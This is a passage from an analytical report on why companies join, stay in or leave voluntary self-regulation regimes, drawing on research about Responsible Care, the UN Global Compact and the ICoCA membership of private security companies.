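Lenox and Nash compared Responsible Care with three other trade association programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003), more polluting companies tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had expelled members for breaking the rules, and the others had not.

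This is what the signalling example predicts, since a poor company will not pay to join a club that is likely to throw it out. But four programmes are a very small sample, and they differed in many other ways, including the industries they covered. Lenox presents the link with expulsion as speculation. The causation could also run the other way, because an association with mostly clean members can expel the few others without losing much income.

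Lenox also describes "loners", companies that behave well but do not join, which the signalling example leaves out. Some already have their own environmental programme and don't want to disrupt it. Others may fear that joining would harm their reputation, because members of Responsible Care polluted more on average and some Wall Street analysts thought the members overly conservative. Staying out is therefore weak evidence of bad conduct, especially if the regime has few checks.

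Responsible Care later became stricter. In 2002, Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* quoted the programme's reply to the research that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security programme now had outside verification. According to a federal report cited in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King and Lenox's research directly helped improve the programme. Their findings therefore apply to Responsible Care in the 1990s and may not apply today.

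### Did the industry get its reputation back?

If companies join to repair a shared reputation, an accident at one company should do less damage to the others once the regime exists. Barnett and King tested this with the share prices of 735 American companies that had chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They searched newspapers and found 359 possible accidents at chemical plants and refineries. They kept 92 that had injured or killed somebody, that they could date and trace to a company, and that did not coincide with other news about that company. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme.

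For each accident, Barnett and King calculated how far every other company's share price had moved from its expected value after five days. The company that had the accident lost about 1 percent on average over the whole period. Other companies in the same line of business lost an average of about 0.3 percent per accident before Bhopal, about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and almost nothing afterwards.

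To test whether the decline simply reflected investors forgetting Bhopal, Barnett and King added the time since the disaster to their analysis, but it did not explain the change. They also found that the improvement came from accidents at member companies doing less harm to rivals. Before the programme, an accident at a company in the trade association hurt rivals about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident elsewhere, and this difference disappeared once the programme began.

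When another company had an accident, members' shares held up no better than non-members', which suggests that investors did not treat membership as a sign of safer plants. The result is consistent with the programme repairing the whole industry's reputation, which would benefit companies outside it just as much. Barnett and King also found signs that the kinds of companies that joined were more exposed to other companies' accidents than their size and business would suggest, which would give them a stronger reason to pay for the repair.

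These results do not conflict with King and Lenox's, because a programme can repair an industry's reputation without changing what its members emit. Barnett and King think that information explains much of the improvement in reputation. Members ran thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved its emergency response centre. One city manager said that touring an Exxon plant had removed many of his fears, and that the company's openness mattered to him even though he still expected accidents. Investors may have learned that an accident at a member company was unlikely to bring new laws or boycotts, but not necessarily that members had fewer accidents.

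The effect is small compared with everything else that moves share prices, and the analysis explains only 1 to 2 percent of the variation. Barnett and King do not insist that losses of this size led companies to create the programme. Fear of another Bhopal could have been a much stronger motive, but their data cannot measure it.

### Joining to keep a law away

Companies may also join because they fear a law that would cost them more than joining. This motive differs from hiding a poor record, because a company with a good record can dislike a law just as much. Van 't Veld and Kotchen credit this explanation to Segerson and Miceli (1998) and Lyon and Maxwell (2003).

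Segerson and Miceli model a negotiation between a regulator and an industry. If the two sides fail to agree on a voluntary cut in pollution, a legislature may impose a compulsory one. In an invented example, the law would require a cut of 50 tonnes at a cost of 2 per tonne, and has a 40 percent chance of passing. The industry therefore faces an expected cost of 40. If companies can choose their own methods, each tonne costs them only 1.6, so they would rather cut up to 25 tonnes voluntarily than risk the law. The regulator can expect 20 tonnes from the possible law, so it will accept anything above that. The two sides will settle somewhere between 20 and 25 tonnes, depending on which bargains better.

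If the law has only a 10 percent chance of passing, the range falls to between 5 and 6.25 tonnes. The industry can keep its pledge and still do far less than the law would have required. An outsider judging such a pledge therefore needs to know how likely the law was to pass when companies signed.

In their work on pre-emption, Lyon and Maxwell also consider the campaigners who would have to fight for the law. Suppose that campaigners value each tonne at 1, and that a campaign certain to win the 50-tonne law would cost them 30. If the industry voluntarily cuts 20 tonnes, the law would add only 30, so the campaign is no longer worth its cost. If campaigners are harder to organise and the campaign would cost 45, the industry needs to cut only 5 tonnes. Companies facing well-organised opponents should therefore promise more. Lyon and Maxwell also note that government agencies often promote voluntary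 programmes because they lack the legal power to impose compulsory ones, in which case the threat behind the programme may be weak from the start.

If a voluntary programme prevents a law, every company in the industry benefits, including those that didn't join. Segerson and Dawson (2001), whose work Lenox summarises, explain why some companies join anyway. Suppose a law would cost each of ten companies 10. A programme that costs each member 6 would prevent the law if at least six companies joined. Once exactly six have joined, any member that left would bring in the law and pay 10 instead of 6, so all six stay. The other four are free riders and pay nothing.

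The history of Responsible Care fits this motive. According to King and Lenox, the trade association's original purpose was to protect its members from harmful regulation, and Lenox reports that the association gave avoiding regulation as one reason for the programme. This is evidence of what the industry wanted, but it does not show that a law was likely or that the programme stopped one.

The same threat can make members comply if a regulator is watching. American nuclear companies formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. King and Lenox report that the institute twice sent its assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than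 Responsible Care, and its members competed less with one another, so the regulator may not fully explain its success.

Without such pressure, even savings may not bring companies in. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes a project between the chemical company Dow and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The project cut toxic emissions by 37 percent and saved $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other companies to run similar projects, but none accepted. Some may have expected to save less than Dow, but the response suggests that one company's success is seldom enough to persuade others.

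### Do members of the UN Global Compact behave better?

The UN Global Compact is close to the unchecked regime in the invented example because nobody verifies its members' conduct. Berliner and Prakash (2015) compared members with non-members on human rights and the environment, using data on about 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010 and several methods to account for companies choosing whether to join. Members did worse than non-members on the most important and expensive kinds of conduct, and better only on cheaper, more superficial ones.

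This pattern supports the idea that companies join to look responsible, and it is more specific than a finding that members do nothing. Such companies will take the easiest steps, so an outsider who counts policies and statements will get too favourable an impression. As with ISO 14001, however, the result depends on the statistical adjustments. A company might join because it expects trouble, and its later record would then look bad even if membership had helped a little.

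Thrall (2021) used data from the Business and Human Rights Resource Center on how companies respond to accusations of human rights abuse, and found that Compact members were significantly more likely to respond transparently. Thrall's explanation is that Compact members gain some of the UN's legitimacy, so they risk less by answering openly. This finding is hard to reconcile with the view that members join only to hide, but both can be true because answering an accusation is usually much cheaper than fixing its cause.

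*Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?* challenges Berliner and Prakash more strongly. It covers companies around the world from 2007 to 2015 and measures their conduct by harmful incidents rather than by what they say about themselves. Privately owned companies had significantly fewer incidents after joining the Compact. Companies listed on a stock exchange did not, and they were more likely to take steps that had no real effect.

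The two studies may agree more than they seem to, because large American companies like those Berliner and Prakash studied are mostly listed. One possible reason for the difference between listed and private companies is that managers of listed companies have more shareholders and analysts to impress, so appearing responsible is worth more to them. Another is that journalists pay less attention to private companies, so a count of incidents may miss more of what they do. Either way, a customer who knows only that a company has signed the Compact cannot tell whether its conduct is likely to improve or worsen.

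### Which observations would tell the explanations apart?

Joining to forestall a law has its own column here, since it predicts different timing from joining to hide a poor record.

| | To stand out | To repair a shared reputation | To hide a poor record | To forestall a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' records before joining | Better than non-members' | Good or bad, but members are large and well known | Worse than non-members' | Good or bad, but the law would cost members a lot |
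| When companies join | Once the checks are credible | After a scandal anywhere in the industry | After trouble of their own | When a law looks likely |
| Who benefits | Members only | Non-members too | Members, until outsiders catch on | Every company the law would have covered |
| What happens if checks become stricter | Good companies join | Most members stay | Members with poor records leave | Most members stay while the threat lasts |

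Members' records are the easiest of these to collect, but they can mislead on their own. Large companies in a polluting industry have the worst emissions and the most to lose from a scandal at another company, so heavy polluters could have joined to repair the industry's reputation or to cover for their own pollution. A researcher has to compare companies of similar size in the same line of business, as King and Lenox did, and use members' records from before they joined.

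Signing dates help to separate the other motives. If companies sign soon after a rival's accident, when no law is under discussion, they are probably trying to repair the industry's reputation. If they sign while a bill is before the legislature and lose interest once it fails, they were probably trying to stop the bill. But a disaster like Bhopal often also makes a new law more likely, and then dates alone cannot separate the two motives.

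The best way to test why companies joined a regime is to study what happens when it adds outside checks without changing its standard. A member that already meets the standard loses little beyond the cost of the audit, but one that joined to hide a poor record must comply, leave or risk expulsion. If the companies that leave had worse records than those that stay, many of them probably joined to hide those records. Responsible Care's changes in 2002 come close to such a test, but the association replaced its codes at the same time, so a company that left might have objected to the new rules rather than the checks.

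## Why did private security companies join ICoCA, and why did many early signers not follow?

For three years before ICoCA opened in September 2013, a private security company could adopt the International Code of Conduct by signing a letter. It paid nothing, and no outside body audited it or heard complaints against it. By June 2013, 659 companies had signed. To join ICoCA, a company had to apply, pay dues and accept that the association would certify it, monitor it and handle complaints against it. The code itself stayed the same, so the drop from signers to members gives a rough idea of how much the new requirements deterred companies.

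### From 659 signatures to 147 members

Most of the signatories did not join. *Oversight Mechanism for Private Security Service Providers Begins Operations* (ICoCA, 2013) reports that representatives of 135 private security companies, governments and human rights organisations took part in the launch, but it is unclear from the wording whether all 135 were companies. *Norway joins the ICoCA as a government member* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre), an undated notice probably from the association's first months, gives a clearer count. By then 147 companies had joined, equal to 22 percent of the 659 signatories. At least 512 signatories had stayed out, and more if some of the 147 had never signed the letter.

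Members had to pay, and they could also expect an audit or a complaint, whereas a company that had signed the letter and ignored the code had risked very little. Members also got little in return at first. Four years after the launch, only nine companies had ICoCA certification, so clients that wanted a certified provider had very few to choose from.

Some of the 512 never made a decision about ICoCA. American troops left Iraq at the end of 2011, and many security contracts ended with their departure. A company that signed in 2010 could have closed, merged or moved into other work by 2013 while its name stayed on the list. But this can't explain the whole fall unless it happened to a great many companies. Even if half of the signatories had disappeared this way, about 330 would have remained, and 147 is less than half of those. So the price probably kept out a large share of the companies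 that could have joined, although nobody can say exactly how large.

Changes in the market may explain more of the next fall, from 147 companies to 101 in October 2017. Most foreign troops had left Afghanistan by the end of 2014, and Somali pirates hijacked far fewer ships after 2012, so clients needed fewer guards on convoys and merchant vessels. Mergers would also have removed some names. ICoCA (2017) counted 44 members that worked at sea, 28 of which also worked on land. Without the same breakdown for 2013, it is impossible to tell how many maritime companies had gone.

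In the 2017 figures, 23 companies had joined since September 2016 and 23 had left, so the total was unchanged despite turnover of more than a fifth of the membership. Of the companies that left, 14 were in the lowest of three revenue bands and only two were in the highest. The lowest band held 43 of the 101 members, on a slightly newer revenue scale, so small companies left at a disproportionately high rate. We would expect this if cost mattered, because although dues rise with revenue, a small company has fewer contracts over which to spread the cost of an audit.

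It is much harder to tell whether the price drove out the companies with the worst conduct, as signalling theory predicts, because ICoCA grouped the companies that left by revenue rather than by conduct. A small company with well-trained guards and no foreign clients had as much reason to save the money as one with misconduct to hide.

### What does membership cost now?

ICoCA has since split its membership requirements into stages, so a company can join as an Affiliate, as a Transitional Member working towards certification, or as a Certified Member.

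| | Affiliate | Transitional Member | Certified Member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in the association | No | Yes | Yes |
| Certification | Not required | Required by a deadline, usually two or three years after joining | Must stay current |
| Dues, yearly self-assessment and monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companies on 1 November 2024 | 73 | 17 | 67 |
| Joined at this grade in the following year | 12 | 11 | 11 |
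| Companies on 1 November 2025 | 70 | 22 | 85 |

ICoCA accepts outside audits against two standards for work on land, the international ISO 18788 and the American PSC.1, and one for work at sea, ISO 28007. A certified company has to keep both the auditor's certificate and ICoCA's own certification valid. ICoCA (2025) renewed the certification of SGA Security, which guards sites in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, for three years from October 2025. But SGA's ISO 18788 certificate ran only until June 2026, and ICoCA's certification is void without it.

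A Transitional Member has to pass a review of its policies and procedures before it gets any certificate. ICoCA had already checked NEC Security Services' policies and procedures against the code when it admitted the company (ICoCA 2024). An Affiliate can keep that status indefinitely. ICoCA's staff told the board in April 2026 that some Affiliates lack the capacity to obtain an ISO certificate, while others have no clients that ask for one. These companies already pay dues, so the audit is probably the bigger obstacle for them.

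The audit has become easier to arrange. ICoCA had approved eight certification bodies in 2023 and fifteen by June 2025, including one in Cairo. After ICoCA's first visit to Egypt in May 2025, the country's accreditation council began accrediting auditors for ISO 18788, and one of them audited a local member, All Care. A company that hires an auditor in its own country saves at least the travel costs and may find one who knows the local law.

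Companies paid ICoCA about 650,000 Swiss francs in annual fees in 2024, or roughly 4,100 francs each, according to the accounts in its annual report (ICoCA, 2025). Applicants paid another 33,000 francs in joining fees. Small companies supplied about two thirds of the annual fees. Income from large companies fell from 138,000 to 102,000 francs in a year, while income from medium-sized ones rose by 31,000. One or more large companies may have shrunk into a lower fee band, but ICoCA also revised its dues at the end of 2023, which could explain some of the change.

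Dues do not cover ICoCA's spending. In 2024 it spent about two million francs, or almost 13,000 for each company, and governments contributed about 943,000. Nearly half of the government money was for particular projects, and the rest helped run the association. In theory, a sponsor may have to support a club until it reaches critical mass. ICoCA still needed this support eleven years after its launch, and it also had to draw on its reserve. If companies had to pay the full cost, many of the smaller ones would presumably leave.

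That guess gets some support from a price cut at the end of 2023, when ICoCA created a cheaper membership class for very small companies. ICoCA (2025) reported that this had brought in local companies and reduced departures among small ones whose revenue was falling. It gave no figures for either effect, and the whole association was growing at the time, but the companies that stayed were those least able to afford the old fee.

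### How many companies are leaving?

ICoCA's membership has recovered since 2017 and now exceeds the early count of 147, though it is still far below the number of signatures.

| Date | Companies | Of which certified |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | 659 signatories | None |
| First months of ICoCA | 147 | None |
| October 2017 | 101 | 9 |
| June 2024 | 142 | Not given |
| November 2024 | 157 | 67 |
| November 2025 | 177 | 85 |
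| April 2026 | 189 | More than half |

ICoCA says it has grown by nearly 18 percent a year since 2022, though growth in the latest full year was just under 13 percent. By the churn formula, 34 companies joined that year and 14 left. Those 14 were about 9 percent of the companies that were members at the start of the year, compared with 23 percent in the thirteen months to October 2017. Member companies now seem much more likely to stay.

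All of the net growth came from companies that had passed the audit or promised to pass it. The number of Certified Members rose by 18, although only 11 companies joined at that grade, so at least seven must have moved up from a lower one. The number of Affiliates fell by three, even though 12 new ones joined. If companies mainly wanted their names on a list, the cheapest grade should have grown fastest.

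In the second quarter of 2024, ICoCA terminated the memberships of five companies and admitted three others (ICoCA, 2024). It did not name the five or give its reasons, which could have ranged from unpaid dues to a breach of the code. ICoCA recorded no terminations for 2025, but that figure appears in a summary of monitoring and complaints and may cover only removals for misconduct.

Some of the companies that left in 2025 may have done so because they lost their clients. In May 2025, ICoCA's director told the board that many security companies had lost contracts because of cuts in foreign aid, especially contracts with humanitarian agencies. A company that joined to win such work has little reason to renew its membership when the work ends.

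People filed nine complaints against ICoCA's companies in 2025, and the association was following seven active compliance concerns. It turned away nine more complaints because they were not about private security companies. One complaint for every twenty companies is not many in a trade that sends armed guards into war zones. The companies may behave well, but the people they harm may also not know they can complain. In October 2025 ICoCA proposed letting companies offer ways to complain other than a website, partly because few people use the internet in many of the countries where members work.

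The most recent count is from a board meeting in April 2026, when ICoCA (2026) had 189 companies, including its first from Burundi and Panama. That was 12 more than in November 2025, but ICoCA did not report how many companies joined in between, so its figures don't show how many left. In November 2024, ICoCA's staff expected 165 companies by the end of the year (ICoCA 2024), but the growth rates it reported later imply about 159.

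### Clients that ask for membership

ICoCA's staff told its board in April 2026 that growth in membership came largely from conditions in tenders, and that clients drove about 90 percent of demand. They did not explain how they arrived at that figure. ICoCA's word alone would be weak evidence, because it also uses the promise of contracts to recruit companies. But membership in Uganda and Iraq has followed tenders closely enough to make the explanation convincing.

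Few Ugandan security companies had any contact with ICoCA before 2023. Then work began on the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, led by the French company TotalEnergies, and its security tenders referred to both ICoCA and ISO 18788. Within two years, ICoCA's membership in the country rose from zero to seven. A later count put the number at four before 2023, all of them international companies, and ten in 2025. It probably includes foreign companies that the earlier count left out. Many of the new companies joined as Affiliates and then began working towards ISO 18788 certification.

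The tenders explain why Ugandan companies started to join ICoCA better than visits from its staff do. The first wave of interest came in early 2023, well before the staff visited Uganda in July and November 2024. On those visits, they met the companies and trained their managers, which may have persuaded some companies to join and helped to keep those that already had.

Iraq has more ICoCA companies than any other country. When ICoCA's staff visited Basra in March 2024, 24 companies with headquarters in Iraq belonged to the association, as did at least five international companies working there. About 80 licensed security companies were thought to be active in the country, so more than a third had joined. In Uganda, which has 324 registered companies, the share is about 3 percent.

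Much of this difference comes from who the clients are. International oil companies generate most of the demand for security around Basra, where the Rumaila field alone produces about a third of Iraq's oil. TotalEnergies was among the first to insist on ICoCA membership, and according to ICoCA, PetroChina, Sinopec, Petronas and several others have since added membership or certification to their tenders. When most of the large local buyers set the same condition, a security company cannot avoid it by switching clients. By late 2024 the main security companies had all joined, and membership growth in Iraq slowed.

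The code may also be easier for Iraqi companies to follow. They need a government licence, which they lose if they break the rules, and they must pay Iraqi staff a minimum wage of almost $500 a month, which ICoCA considers more than a living wage. A company that already meets these requirements has less to change before an audit, which probably made joining easier. But this can't explain the timing, because the rapid growth of 2022 and 2023 came as the oil companies were adding ICoCA to their tenders.

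Governments can create the same pressure on a smaller scale. Swiss embassies, for example, require certification in their security contracts. ICoCA's staff think such diplomacy explains some of the spread to new countries. They also think a few companies join because they agree with the association's aims, often after contact with civil society groups. War also increases membership because it brings in international clients. Interest from Egypt and Lebanon rose in 2025, which ICoCA attributed to the conflict in Gaza.

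ICoCA asks much less of clients than of security companies. A mining or oil company can become an Observer, with no vote, by submitting a statement of support, as BP, Glencore and Rio Tinto have. ICoCA did not bill Observers in 2024 and has no formal terms of reference for them. Its staff described some as highly active and others as passive. In April 2026 they suggested that applicants should first show real commitment, for instance by mentioning ICoCA in their procurement documents. Until ICoCA requires this, an Observer, much like a security company that signed the letter in 2010, can associate itself with the code without requiring its guards to follow it.

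### Who stays out?

Companies whose clients never ask about ICoCA are probably the largest group outside it. Many clients buy security on price alone, and ICoCA (2024) argues that this forces companies to cut corners to stay competitive. In its surveys of guards, 68 percent of those interviewed in Kenya reported earning less than the minimum wage, and 71 percent in Uganda regularly worked seven days a week. These figures are for the industry in general, not for non-members in particular. Still, a company that treats its guards like this would have to raise wages or hire more people to comply with the code, and would then lose its contracts to cheaper rivals. When ICoCA (2025) discussed the problem with its board that June, the members were still looking for ways to make such clients contract more responsibly.

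ICoCA has hardly entered South Africa, a large market with about 586,000 working guards, more than four for every police officer. Its staff visited three times in eight months, yet none of the 64 companies that joined in the two years to October 2025 came from South Africa. In June 2025 they thought they might enter the market through Ghana, where two South African companies had shown interest. One likely reason is that most South African guards protect local homes, shops and offices, whose owners have no use for an international certificate. South Africa also has its own regulator and wage agreements, so local clients may feel that they have enough protection. Both reasons are inferences, since ICoCA did not report what the companies said.

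Other companies stay out but get some of the work anyway. A certified company can win a contract open only to members and then subcontract part of it to a smaller firm that doesn't belong, which free rides on the certificate. ICoCA's staff named this as a priority in April 2026, which suggests it happens often enough to worry them.

Russia is also missing from the home countries of those 64 companies. This suggests that no Russian company joined in that period, but it doesn't show whether any applied or whether ICoCA had a Russian member at another time. The best-known Russian provider, the Wagner Group, fought for African governments that hired it as a military force. Such clients are unlikely to require a human rights code, so a company that depends on them would gain little from membership and would expose itself to complaints. That would explain why similar companies stay away, though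 this explanation is inferred from their incentives rather than their statements.

ICoCA admitted a Chinese company as an Affiliate in the spring of 2024, and the tenders of PetroChina and Sinopec give any security company, Chinese or not, that wants to work for them in Iraq the same reason to join. The audit may be a greater obstacle for companies that work mostly under Chinese rules. ICoCA (2025) told its board in October 2025 that one of its companies had asked it to consider accepting a Chinese national standard, GB/T 42675, for certification. The standard overlaps about 95 percent with ISO 18788, but it replaces references to international law and to bodies like ICoCA with Chinese equivalents. ICoCA's compliance committee split five to one over the request, and the board did not yet have to decide.

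If ICoCA accepts the Chinese standard, companies already certified to it could join without paying for a second audit, and more of them probably would. But the passages that the Chinese standard replaces include the references to international law, which the code requires companies to respect. Unless ICoCA checked compliance with international law itself, a Chinese company could obtain the same ICoCA certificate as its competitors after a less demanding audit.

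## Which companies drop out of the UN Global Compact?

The UN Global Compact removes far more companies than ICoCA does, mostly for failing to submit an annual report. Small companies drop out more often than large ones, and late joiners more often than early ones. It is harder to establish why companies don't report, because the Compact's website gives the same label to a company that lacks the resources to write the report and one that never intended to write it.

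### What happens to a company that doesn't report?

The annual Communication on Progress has two parts, according to the UN Global Compact's *The Communication on Progress*. The chief executive signs a standard statement of support for the Ten Principles, and the company fills in a questionnaire about its policies and results. In 2025, a company could upload its own sustainability report instead of filling in the questionnaire.

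New members don't have to report until the calendar year after they join. A company that joined in January 2025 therefore had until 31 July 2026 to file its first report. When a company misses the July deadline, the Compact immediately suspends its access to the network's resources, according to Consultancy.eu's *Submitting the Communication on Progress to the UNGC*. If the company that joined in January 2025 still hasn't filed by the end of December 2026, the Compact will delist it on 1 January 2027, almost two years after it joined.

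The Compact used to wait longer before removing companies that failed to report. Under the rules in the UN Global Compact's *630 Companies Delisted as Part of Integrity Measures* (2008), a company that missed its reporting deadline became "non-communicating". If it missed the next one as well, it became "inactive", and the Compact removed it only after another year. A company that never reported could remain a participant for about three years.

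The UN Global Compact's delisting policy separates integrity reasons from other, mostly administrative ones. Missing reports and ignoring accusations both count as integrity matters. A company has two months to answer concerns that an outsider has raised with the Compact, which can delist the company if it stays silent for another year. The Compact may also remove companies that gave false information when they applied, seriously misused the UN's name or logo, or lost their place on the UN's vendor list. As a last resort, it can delist a company that admits egregious abuses of its principles or is found guilty of them in court.

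Administrative reasons for leaving include written withdrawals, mergers, non-payment, and a parent company's decision to cover its subsidiaries with a single membership. The Compact can delist a company that hasn't paid its contribution within 120 days of the invoice. Rule changes can also remove members. In October 2017, the Compact began to delist tobacco companies, however well they had reported (UN Global Compact, 2017).

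An integrity delisting is weak evidence of misconduct because the category includes both companies that missed the July deadline and companies convicted of bribery. Outsiders can tell them apart only by reading the specific reason on each company's profile. The UN Global Compact's *Integrity Measures Note* acknowledges this limit, stating that the Compact "does not aspire to become a compliance based initiative".

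### How many companies have left?

The UN Global Compact removed 335 companies from its list in October 2006, according to its *335 Companies Delisted as Part of Quality Drive* (2006), but its formal delisting policy took effect only in January 2008. It removed 394 companies that month and another 236 by 25 June, for a total of 630. In the same half-year 701 companies joined, so the number of participating companies grew by about 70, to 4,619, leaving aside withdrawals and mergers. By 6 October 2009 the Compact had removed 1,005 companies under the policy, 375 more than in June 2008, according to Ecotextile News' *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008*.

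| Period | Removed | Joined | On the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2008 | 630 companies | 701 companies | 4,619 companies |
| July 2008 to early October 2009 | 375 companies | Not given | Not given |
| 2014 | 657 companies | 729 companies from July to December | About 8,300 companies |
| January to October 2015 | 984 companies | 1,072 companies | Not given |
| September 2024 to May 2026 | About 4,560 participants, including non-businesses | Not given | More than 20,000 companies and about 3,000 non-businesses |

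All the removals in the table up to 2015 were for failing to report. They amounted to about 8 percent of companies in 2014 and almost 12 percent in the first ten months of 2015. *The delisting dilemma* (Larsen 2015) covers every company that had joined by the end of 2014. More than 13,000 had joined since 2000 and 8,300 were still active, so over a third had left.

The business scholar Rasche (2015) warned in *UN Global Compact Expels More Participants than New Participants Join* that membership might soon stagnate, and thought the UN's target of 20,000 participants by 2020 was out of reach. The Compact seems to have missed that date, but it reported having more than 20,000 companies by its 25th anniversary (UN Global Compact, 2025). It grew despite high turnover because it kept finding new companies to replace those that left.

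Later counts of departures need more care because the Compact's public list of delisted participants mixes companies with charities, associations and other non-business members, including the Compact's own network in Singapore. Since October 2013, non-business participants have had to report every two years. When the first deadlines passed in November 2016, the number of non-business participants fell from 5,332 to 2,983. Rasche (2016), in *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants*, noticed the drop by comparing two of the Compact's monthly bulletins.

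By then the Compact had also delisted about 7,500 businesses. Rasche welcomed the removal of silent charities but objected that, almost three weeks later, the Compact's news pages had still not mentioned it. In Van 't Veld and Kotchen's model, a club gains more from expelling members when outsiders hear about it.

A copy of the public list of delisted companies from about September 2024 contains 16,107 names, and a later copy, with an entry for 3 May 2026, contains 20,671. Two annual removals took place between the copies, on 1 January 2025 and 1 January 2026, so the increase averages roughly 2,300 names per removal, or about a tenth of all participants. Between November 2016 and September 2024, the list probably grew by only about 800 names a year. The comparison isn't exact because the heading of the 2024 copy mentions only failures to report, while the newer heading covers every reason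 for delisting. Some of the extra names may therefore belong to companies that withdrew or merged years ago.

*2026 Annual Letter to UN Global Compact Participants from Sanda Ojiambo* (Ojiambo, 2026) still gives the membership as over 20,000 companies. The UN Global Compact's year-end review, *2025*, gives it as "more than 23,000 companies", which probably includes the 3,000 or so non-business participants. More than 170 companies joined the American network during 2025, and it ended the year with about 1,130 members, according to Sustainability Online's *More than 170 companies joined the UN Global Compact Network USA*. About 15 percent of its members were therefore in their first year.

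### Small companies, late joiners and weak institutions

*Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?* (2020), the broadest study of who leaves, covers all 15,853 businesses that the Compact listed as active or delisted between 2000 and 2015. Small and medium-sized companies were more likely to leave than larger or publicly traded ones, and companies that joined late were more likely to leave than those that joined early. Companies were less likely to leave if their country had a local network, the Compact's name for a national branch.

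The study shows that small companies leave at a higher rate than larger ones, which a list of departures alone cannot establish. Rasche observed in 2015 that the vast majority of delisted companies had fewer than 250 employees, but that would also be true if most members were small and every company had the same chance of leaving.

*What Firms Leave Multi-stakeholder Initiatives?* (2018), an earlier conference version of the research, used the same 15,853 participants but reported the opposite result for early adopters. The published article supersedes it, but the reversal suggests that the result may be sensitive to method. Early joiners have had more time to leave, which complicates the comparison. Suppose that 5 percent of the companies that joined in 2001 leave each year, and 10 percent of those that joined in 2012. By 2015, about half of the first group but only about a quarter of the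 second have gone. Counting total departures would make the early joiners look less loyal, even though they leave at a lower yearly rate. Something like this might explain why the two versions differ, but that is only a guess.

If early adopters do stay longer, one likely reason is that they had few other companies to copy when they signed. A company that joined in 2001 probably had its own reason for doing so. By 2012 a company could join because its competitors had, even if its managers cared little about the Ten Principles.

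The benefit of a local network also has several possible explanations. *Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives?* discusses "legitimacy spillover", in which the good standing of a local network's participants can extend to others. A simpler explanation is that someone from the network who speaks the company's language may phone it before the deadline. The causation could also run the other way, if companies that took the Compact seriously were the ones that set up a network in their country. This matters for the Compact's plans because it had local networks in 86 countries in 2014, whereas Ojiambo counts "more than 60" country networks and five regional hubs in 2026. The hubs may cover some of the difference.

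A company's home country is linked to its chance of being delisted, even after allowing for its size and industry. In the early years of delisting, companies from countries with well-functioning public institutions were less likely to be removed. The link with economic openness was weaker. Countries that invested more abroad per head, or ranked as more competitive, had a smaller share of delisted companies. Companies in well-governed countries may already keep the records that the Compact's report requires, and those with foreign customers may have more use for a UN label. But such countries also tend to be richer, so it is hard to be sure that the institutions themselves keep companies in.

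### Why do companies stop reporting?

A small company might stop reporting because the report costs too much, because membership was never worth much to it, or because it joined without meaning to comply. The Compact records all three cases the same way.

Suppose a haulage firm gains 3 a year from membership but would have to spend 5 on the report, because it has never collected the data. A software company could write its report for 1 but gains only 0.5, because none of its customers has heard of the Compact. A clothing exporter could also report for 1, but it joined to use the logo in one large bid and planned from the start to ignore its obligations as a member. All three ignore the Compact's reminders, and on 1 January it delists them for failure to report.

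The three companies would respond differently to a change in the rules. If a local network did half of the work on the haulage firm's report, the cost would fall to 2.5 and the firm would stay. The same help would leave the software company nearly indifferent between staying and leaving, and better publicity for the Compact would probably do more to keep it. The exporter would still leave once the bid was over. Requiring a report before admission might have stopped it from joining, unless the bid was worth the work of writing one.

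Some companies on the list have gone out of business. The Compact has a separate category for organisations that no longer exist, but somebody has to tell it that a company has closed, and a bankrupt company is unlikely to send a report or a letter of withdrawal. Small companies close more often than large ones, so part of the difference in their dropout rates may have nothing to do with the Compact.

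The studies give some support to the cost explanation. Many large companies already publish a sustainability report, so the Compact's requirement adds little to their work, while a company with 20 employees may have to start from nothing. The lower dropout rate in countries with a local network also fits, if the networks help companies to report. But the report is not very demanding. One of its two parts is a standard statement that needs only a signature, and nobody checks the answers in the other, so a company that wanted to stay could usually submit a report.

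Rasche suggests that small companies may lack the resources to act and report, or may not value the Compact enough to spend resources on it. These reasons are hard to separate, because a company that complains about the cost is usually weighing it against the benefits. Rasche argues that small companies gain little legitimacy from a connection with the UN, since they depend mostly on their local communities.

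Listed companies seem to have more to lose. *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors* examined how share prices moved when the Compact marked companies as non-communicating for failing to report. Over five trading days, the shares performed an average of 1.6 percent worse than expected. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $16 million, far more than a report costs. This would help explain why listed companies stay.

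The figure is surprisingly large, though. Barnett and King found that American chemical companies lost only about 1 percent after accidents that injured or killed somebody, and it would be odd if investors cared more about a late report. A company that misses its report may also have other problems, such as a change of management or falling sales, and investors may be reacting to those.

The evidence that companies join without meaning to comply is mostly indirect. Joining is easy, the first report isn't due for a long time, and late adopters leave more often. Rasche blames the high turnover partly on the low entry barrier, and proposes requiring companies to submit a report before joining. Rasche thinks this would be difficult without changing how the Compact governs itself. The board has to approve any major reform, and in 2015 business representatives held 17 of its 25 seats.

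The timing of departures would be a better test. A company that never meant to comply should leave without filing a report, whereas one that tried membership and found it useless would more often file once or twice and then stop. A researcher could check this because the Compact publishes both the reports and the delisting dates. Some cases would remain ambiguous, since an honest company may also leave without filing once it opens the questionnaire and sees how much work the report involves. Filing every year also doesn't show that a company keeps its promises, because the evidence on how members behave is mixed.

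### Leaving by letter, and coming back

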